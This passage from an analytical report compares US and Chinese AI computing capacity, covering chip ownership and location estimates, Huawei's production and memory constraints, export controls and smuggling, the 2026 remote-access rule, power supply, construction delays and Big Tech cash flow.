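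The ownership and customs estimates are easier to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total. If the recorded chips, with their 5% share, make up the other two-thirds, China's full share was about 8%. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's share between about 6% and 12%. The customs figure of 10% is within that range. Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei could account for some of the remaining difference.

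| Basis | What it covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from customs records | Compute added from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
| Ownership, from company accounts | Stock at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At least 13 to 1 |
| Ownership plus smuggled chips | The same stock, with Epoch's median estimate of smuggling | At least 71% | About 8% | At least 9 to 1 |
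| Location, from a list of clusters | Known clusters in May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |

*China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast script from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. That ratio would fit the ownership data if American companies held a little over 80% of the world's compute and smuggled chips didn't count. It is almost certainly too high as a measure of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

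Weak information about China affects all of these methods. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity, including non-AI computing, differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant of Chinese data centres files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 buildings in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, though both totals include non-AI computing.

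### Chips that China rents abroad

The shares in the table exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies as of November 2026. If the 10% located in China is the other four-fifths, China's share by use is between 12% and 13%. This figure is rough because it combines two sources that count differently.

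Rented chips matter more for training the best models, because that takes many chips in one place. Counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly as much as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Almost all the rented capacity that can be traced to particular sites is at three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

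These estimates have changed a lot. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided more than a third of all Chinese compute. Its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still put the share at two-fifths in mid-November, shortly before the new model roughly halved it. The estimate of China's total compute has also risen. In April it was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure that two of the newsletter's analysts reached independently, one by adding up chips and the other by working out how much compute China's models need. If 1.2 million is now a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million. New chips must explain some of that increase and the change of model the rest. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative, and they could soon be out of date because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for such remote rentals.

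The American figure is similarly uncertain because foreign companies can also rent chips in the United States. The November rule doesn't yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 72% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the compute inside the country Americans use, although American companies also use chips abroad.

### The Gulf states' share

Epoch's summary of the customs data has no separate figure for the Gulf states. Countries other than the United States and China account for about 18% of the compute added since 2022, and the Gulf's share is surely well below that, because the 18% also includes Europe, Japan, India and Southeast Asia. Southeast Asia accounts for a good deal of it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative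 to the size of their economies.

An American ally with a few very large sites could still rank high among the smaller holders, but the customs data don't support the much larger totals sometimes published. For example, Voronoi (2025) ranked the UAE second with over 23 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's total for the whole world.

### One Chinese site in detail

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its compute without an official chip count, starting with satellite images of the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the building's computers can draw.

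The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That left four buildings with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of them appear to be running. In one image, water vapour seems to rise from a cooling tower, and in another the fans show the coloured blur typical of moving parts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that about 76% of the space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, and estimates 170 megawatts for those three buildings.

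To work out which chips use that power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after it sells them, and matched each building's opening date to the company's sales at the time. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, the 910Cs come to about 80,000, and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

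The capacity of the site's power equipment broadly supports the estimate of 286 megawatts, which is based on its cooling equipment. The electrical substation can supply about 304 megawatts and the backup generators about 230, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of the study by the Spanish technology website Xataka. These figures don't confirm the number or type of chips, which account for much of the uncertainty.

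The world's largest AI data centre by compute is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has 7% as much compute (3% to 13% across the confidence range) and 18% as much power. The table also includes Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, which has a mixture of chips from 2022 onwards.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 1 |
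|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 276,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 340 MW |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 | $47,000 |
| Cost per megawatt | $38 million | $38 million | $38 million |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, and about 1.7 times as much as Colossus 1. Nvidia's latest chips are also about 2.5 times more efficient, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Xataka cites.

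Its cost per unit is also about 2.5 times that of Colossus 2, but this figure is much less reliable. Epoch's cost estimates for all three sites come to almost exactly $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch multiplied each site's power by a standard price. If so, the difference in cost reflects only the difference in power, not what Huawei actually paid. The true cost may well be lower, since Moody's finds that buildings and cooling are much cheaper in China.

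The difference in efficiency also affects national comparisons. China's share in Epoch's ownership data is about 11% when measured in gigawatts, roughly double its share of computing capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Comparing the United States and China by the power of their AI data centres therefore makes the gap look about half as large as it is in H100-equivalents.

Comparing single sites overstates the US lead. Colossus 2 is 14 times the size of Horinger, while the United States has about 7 times as much compute as China, because the United States concentrates more of its compute in very large sites. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In August 2024 the world's largest AI data centre, Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached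 that size two years later.

### Why China's official totals don't fit

The Chinese government publishes its computing totals in exaflops, a unit of a billion billion operations per second. China's East Data, West Computing programme, which builds data centres in the country's west, aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank.

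Epoch estimates that Horinger's chips can perform 160 billion billion operations per second. That would be more than half of the official target for all of China, 300 billion billion (300 exaflops), which is implausible for one campus. Dividing the target by the H100's speed gives an equally implausible national total of about 152,000 H100-equivalents, one-eighteenth of ChinaTalk's April estimate.

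The numbers don't match because the government's target is for 32-bit arithmetic and Epoch's figures are for 8-bit. Numbers with 32 binary digits are more precise but take much more work to process, so the same chip runs far slower in 32-bit arithmetic. How much slower depends on the chip's design, so converting the 300 exaflops to an 8-bit figure would require knowing which chips make up the total.

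The official total also includes many machines that have little to do with AI. Hanso reports that by 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, but only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the government's term for centres that specialise in AI.

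## Chip supply and export controls

The United States has several times as much AI compute as China mainly because Chinese factories make few advanced chips and American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Those companies get compute by buying chips made in China, importing American chips under licence, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in other countries.

The first three estimates below come from Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production plans (2026) and its *Diversion and resale* (2026). The figure for rented chips comes from ChinaTalk.

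| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 880,000 | Huawei's output in 2026 |
| Licensed or permitted imports | 220,000 | Nvidia's H20 chip only, 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1.2 million | Large clusters in use in November 2026 |

These rows cover different periods and leave gaps, so their sum is not China's total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which it had made or legally imported about 1.2 million. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and the rented chips gives about 3.9 million, whereas ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 6 million. The difference of about 2 million would have to come from recently imported American chips, chips smuggled in 2026, chips from other Chinese designers, or error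 in one of the models.

### What limits Chinese production

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The average Nvidia chip is also six to seven times as powerful. Huawei's output would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share would be at most 6%.

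Huawei's chips are weaker partly because its supplier, SMIC, can't get the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC gets fine detail from older ones by printing a layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

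A designer can make up for low density with a bigger piece of silicon (a die), but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip of which 70% work. At the same defect rate, the share for an 800 mm² AI chip would be:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Huawei seems to have responded by making its dies smaller. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and this year's Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². The newer chip is therefore slower, at about 0.5 H100-equivalents compared with 0.76.

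Memory is the tighter limit on China's AI chip production for now. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data, so leading designs place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months before the restriction, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

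Huawei's product range reflects the shortage. Half of this year's chips, or 750,000, probably use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. These chips suit the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt. They are worse at generating the answer, because the chip then has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Another 430,000 chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000, or 16% of the total, use HBM made in China.

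### How firm the forecast for Huawei is

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM. This does not mean that Huawei's share will fall from 4% to 1%, because the 4% includes chips with foreign HBM and with slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share in 2026 is about 0.5%, so it roughly doubles by 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

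Nvidia's lead in output = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory shortage eases quickly in this forecast, but each gigabyte of memory supports far more computing in an Nvidia chip than in a Huawei chip.

The forecast assumes that CXMT increases the number of silicon wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, with the rest going to competitors such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If those competitors used their share as well as Huawei, all of China would produce about 1.5% as much compute as Nvidia. The comparison also omits chips from other American designers, such as Google.

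Several developments could make the 1% too low, though none of the ones that Epoch AI models would close the gap by 2028:

- **Slower memory.** Huawei could keep making chips without HBM. This year's 750,000 are worth about 380,000 H100-equivalents, but the same number in 2028 would add only about 0.4 percentage points, because Nvidia's output would by then be close to 100 million.
- **Smuggled HBM.** Ten times as much smuggled as domestic HBM would raise the share to 11%. Epoch AI considers this implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion.
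- **Faster expansion.** Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia two years earlier.
- **A different measure.** Counted by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2%. This is the better guide for some kinds of inference.

Huawei also connects its chips into much larger systems than Nvidia's standard rack, which links 72 chips. It plans to ship a system this year that links 8,192. This could narrow the difference in practice for workloads that can be split efficiently across many chips, but Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge whether it would. Memory supply also still limits how many of these systems Huawei can build.

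The biggest uncertainty comes after 2030. Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that chips made with SMIC's older process can match the density of a much newer one. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei reports that the first, in 2026, is 54% denser and uses 41% less power. The first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of TSMC's most advanced planned process in 2031. China can buy most of the machines that bond the layers because export controls don't cover them.

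Stacking multiplies the defect problem. With the yields in the example above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of two-layer chips at 800 mm² would, before counting any bonding failures. Nvidia also expects to sell stacked chips from 2028, on a denser process. LogicFolding could end Huawei's dependence on printing machines it can't buy, but Huawei would catch Nvidia only if Nvidia's own stacking went badly.

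### From the first controls to the H200

American rules on chip sales to China have changed direction several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the October 2022 limit at the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. BIS said that this rule and the stricter one that followed, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

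Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence in April 2025. These chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, 10,000 H100s had a list value of $250 million, or $25,000 each. By this measure, which ignores memory, legal Chinese buyers paid more than three times the H100's list value for the same computing power.

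The United States lifted its restriction on H20 chip exports to China in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Since then, the number of American chips legally entering China has depended on the policies of both governments.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, BIS reviews applications for chips with up to about the H200's processing power case by case. It previously presumed denial. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above that limit. The rule also caps shipments of any product to China at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States, and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before export.

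In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, McGuire (2025) estimated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than its own factories could produce annually until at least 2028 or 2029. The estimate uses the high end of published forecasts for Huawei. Because an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected 2026 output and about half the total that ChinaTalk's figures imply for Chinese companies.

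Sales of three million H200s to China in 2026 now look impossible. McGuire was writing before the January rule, whose 50% cap would require Nvidia to have shipped six million H200s to American customers. By October 2025 it had shipped only four million Hopper chips of all models, including the H200. Reports of H200s going to China began only in August 2026. To deliver three million by the end of the year, Nvidia would have had to ship 600,000 a month, more than its average monthly output of all AI chips.

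### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) combines two estimates of how many chips were diverted to China. One is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other on the market for them inside China, where selling them is legal.

Publicly alleged cases of chip smuggling to China from 2024 and 2025, listed by Epoch AI, total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, which gave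 a median estimate of 530,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' counts suggested there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, Epoch AI arrived at a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from not knowing what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. A share of 25% implies four smuggled chips for every one detected, while 80% implies little more than one. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which made the combined range narrower than either separate range, but averaging works best if the estimates' errors are independent. Some cases appear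 in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

Epoch AI's central estimates of the chips smuggled into China rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, though the increase is more certain than the amounts. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of chips into the country between April and July 2025, when China could not buy the H20 without a licence. The tighter control therefore pushed some buyers into the illegal market, where the newer B200 was the chip most in demand. Prosecutions have since disrupted several large smuggling operations.

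### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

For years the export rules covered shipping chips but not renting out access to them. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was outside the rules because it sent the customer no hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly include renting. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips that were barred from export to China and rent them to a Chinese developer.

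BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of compute. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, but exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. One H100 has about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one data centre.

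A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't identify them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, and for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

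This threshold is very low compared with what Chinese companies rent. Spreading 1.2 million H100-equivalents among sites below it would require about 1,600 data centres, each too small to train a large model. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so how much compute China loses will depend mainly on how many it grants.

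The rule may also be vulnerable in court. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Nvidia appears to have prepared for this reading. Earlier in November it told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

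### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that selling chips would keep foreign developers using American technology. McGuire says concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor was one reason for the H200 decision, but thinks the production figures show the opposite.

Huawei has made more chips than American officials expected. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario put Huawei's output at 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. But much of that output depended on foreign parts. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which Huawei obtained in breach of the controls, and the memory came from South Korea.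 The 2025 total therefore reflects gaps in enforcement more than the capacity of Chinese factories.

Even with those parts, Huawei produced only a small fraction of what China might have bought. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies were buying 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei will make. The real loss is probably smaller, because American demand has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway, and because Beijing might have limited imports to protect its own producers. But Huawei's extra output would have to be very large to make up the difference.

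The critics have stronger evidence in what Chinese firms are building for later. CXMT plans to have 20 times as much HBM capacity in 2028 as at the end of 2025. The controls are surely part of the reason, although a worldwide memory shortage would have encouraged expansion too. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips are also finding faults in Huawei's software and helping to fix them, which is how Nvidia's own software improved. That process is at an early stage. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

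The controls can make China more self-sufficient and still leave it with less computing power, because a country that loses most of its imports meets a larger share of its needs at home even if its own production hardly grows. On the evidence so far, the controls have slowed China substantially, and any benefit to its chip industry is unlikely to outweigh the loss before 2030. After that, the outcome depends on stacked chips and Chinese memory, which are much harder to forecast.

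### Both sides depend on Taiwan

The United States and China both get most of their AI compute from chips made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, including the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. Huawei also still depends partly on Taiwan. The 910C accounts for more than a third of the compute Huawei is producing this year, and many of these chips probably use TSMC dies that Huawei stockpiled. That dependence will shrink as the stockpile runs out and SMIC takes over.

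The United States would lose far more new capacity than China if a war or blockade stopped Taiwanese production. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone, 23 million H100-equivalents, is larger than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted for the whole world. China would lose access to new American chips, but SMIC could continue to supply Huawei.

If Taiwanese production stopped, the United States would still keep its lead for some years, because installed chips would go on working. Huawei would need 23 years to match Nvidia's 2026 output if it made a million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what Epoch AI expects for 2028 with Chinese HBM. It would need less than two years at the 12–18 million a year in the optimistic forecast for 2030. The longer Taiwanese production continues, the larger the American lead in installed chips becomes, but the faster China could catch up if production then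 stopped.

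## Electricity, construction time and finance

A company that has secured chips still needs a site with enough electricity to run them, and money to pay for it all. American companies are short of such sites, while Chinese companies are short of chips. The largest companies in both countries are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

### Getting a connection

The biggest planned data centres will draw as much power as a medium-sized city, so the local utility must first study whether the extra demand would overload its grid. If it would, the data centre must wait for new lines or substations, behind earlier applicants. Typical waits are one to three years in the United States, three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International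 Peace, a think tank.

New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection, which took an average of five years in 2023, compared with less than two in 2000–2007. The approval process dates from a time when developers built a few large plants, and the many smaller wind and solar projects of recent years have overwhelmed it. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, take more than two years to arrive in North America; before the COVID-19 pandemic, they took one. The United States also built fewer long-distance lines, averaging 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, compared with 2,000 from 2012 to 2016.

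The queue overstates demand because developers file speculative and duplicate requests. Industry insiders say developers drop about two-thirds of data-centre requests when utilities ask for payment. Connection times also depend on local rules. Texas lets power stations connect before the grid operator has finished upgrading its lines, if they agree to cut their output when a line would overload. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with typically five to seven elsewhere in the country.

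The time needed to get a permit varies just as much. The operator of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, applied to run ten gas turbines and got permission 11 days later, in January 2025. Elsewhere, local opposition and environmental lawsuits can delay a project for years. Opponents worry about electricity prices, pollution and jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the moratorium is unlikely to take effect but that the opposition behind it is strong and genuine.

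Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. They expect to do so at about 30% of planned American data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 18 months from approval to first operation with on-site gas, and 30 months if it waits for the grid. But on-site power costs more, and turbines are becoming scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

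A cheaper solution would be for data centres to use less power at busy times. Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres if they could reduce their demand 1% of the time.

### How fast each country adds power

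China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to official data reported in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

The ratio of ten to one overstates the difference in usable electricity, because 434 GW of the Chinese total was solar and wind. Solar and wind made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of its electricity output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of solar or wind therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity.

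China is also far ahead in power stations that can run day and night. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by 6% to just over 1,500 GW. This implies an increase of about 85 GW. In the United States, gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW but coal capacity fell by 4.4 GW. Electrek (2026) reports that all American fossil-fuel and nuclear capacity combined grew by a net 0.8 GW.

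American developers plan to add 86 GW of power capacity in 2026, which would be a record. Solar, batteries and wind account for 93% of it, leaving about 6 GW for gas and everything else. Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, make up 28% of the planned capacity.

### Why spare power doesn't make up for missing chips

A data centre needs chips and electricity together, so whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

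usable compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Extra power only helps a country that has chips to use it. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need less than 2 GW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, or about 0.3% of the capacity China added in 2025. Nvidia's expected output is much larger, at 23 million. If the United States gets 78% of those, matching its share of new compute in the first half of 2026, and the chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they will need about 15 GW, more than a quarter of the capacity the United States added in 2025.

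Recent statements by Chinese companies also suggest chips are the limit. In September Alibaba announced plans for more than 20 GW of data-centre capacity by 2032 (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). Two months later its chief executive said the company might lower its long-term targets because governments were changing their rules on computing power (饶 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, Tencent News). Tencent told investors that chip restrictions would make its next model take longer to train (HK01, *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*).

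Plentiful power makes it easier to use inefficient chips. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' baseline, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue at an American AI data centre. If its chips needed 2.5 times as much power for the same work, as Horinger's do compared with Colossus 2's, electricity would still cost less than 12.5% of revenue.

Electricity supply could become an advantage for China if its chip production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Running them at Horinger's efficiency would take 25–38 GW, less than half the thermal generating capacity China added in 2025.

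### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of the same 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in China.

For each country, the model includes estimates of the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff, as well as taxes and the time from approval to first operation. The modeled site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and reaches full capacity a year after it starts operating. The owner initially rents out each chip for $10 an hour, has customers 70% of the time, and replaces the chips every four years. The model adds up twelve years of cash flows and the site's final value, discounted by about 6% a year. Each result is the average of one case where the site starts with on-site gas power and one where it waits for a grid connection.

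On these assumptions an American site is worth about $10 billion, and a one-year delay lowers that by $543 million.

| Change to a 100 MW American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
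| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

The cost of delay comes almost entirely from the discount rate. Moving all the cash flows back by a year reduces their present value by:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 5.7%

That comes to $566 million on $10 billion, close to the model's result. The model assumes that a delay postpones the chip purchase as well as the revenue, so it probably understates the loss for a company whose chips have already arrived. A full site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, and idle chips lose value as better ones come out.

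A delay also reduces a country's share of world compute. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a site that would have accounted for 1% of it on opening would account for 0.3% if it opened a year late with the same chips.

The UAE ranks first, 3.5% above the United States in second place, and Germany ranks last. The ranking largely follows construction time, which is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, while completing American projects nine months sooner would move the United States to first. War in the Middle East could delay projects in the UAE by eighteen months, which would drop the country to fourth.

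The ranking is this sensitive because the leading countries are close together. Losing about 5.5% of its value would put the United States fifth, so Finland, Canada and India must all be within about 5.5% of it. The estimates aren't precise enough to separate them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and the Emirati timeline relies heavily on a single unfinished project.

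They also assume that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. When they checked the prices that Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips, most countries were within a 10% band. Differences within that band can still matter, because in the model a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, which is more than a year's delay takes away.

The finding that delay matters more than electricity prices is more reliable than the ranking, at least for the United States. It may not hold where power is expensive. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about three times as much as in the United States, so doubling its price would probably cost a site more than a one-year delay would.

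### Spending more cash than comes in

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Rhodium Group found that free cash flow fell sharply in both countries in the first half of 2026, and third-quarter results have been worse.

| Combined free cash flow | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
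|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $191 billion | $14 billion | −$14 billion |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) | −16 billion yuan (−$2 billion) | About −120 billion yuan (−$18 billion), without Baidu's third quarter |

The American nine-month figure comes from a Reuters analysis, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). The five companies' operations generated a record $542.9 billion, but their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion.

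Third-quarter free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion fine paid to the European Union. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, partly because late deliveries held its capital expenditure and leases to about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion.

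The Chinese figure adds the third-quarter results of Alibaba (−34.5 billion yuan) and Tencent (−69.1 billion) to Rhodium's total for the first half. Baidu (2026) reports that its operations brought in only 2.8 billion yuan in the quarter, so including its free cash flow would probably not change the total much.

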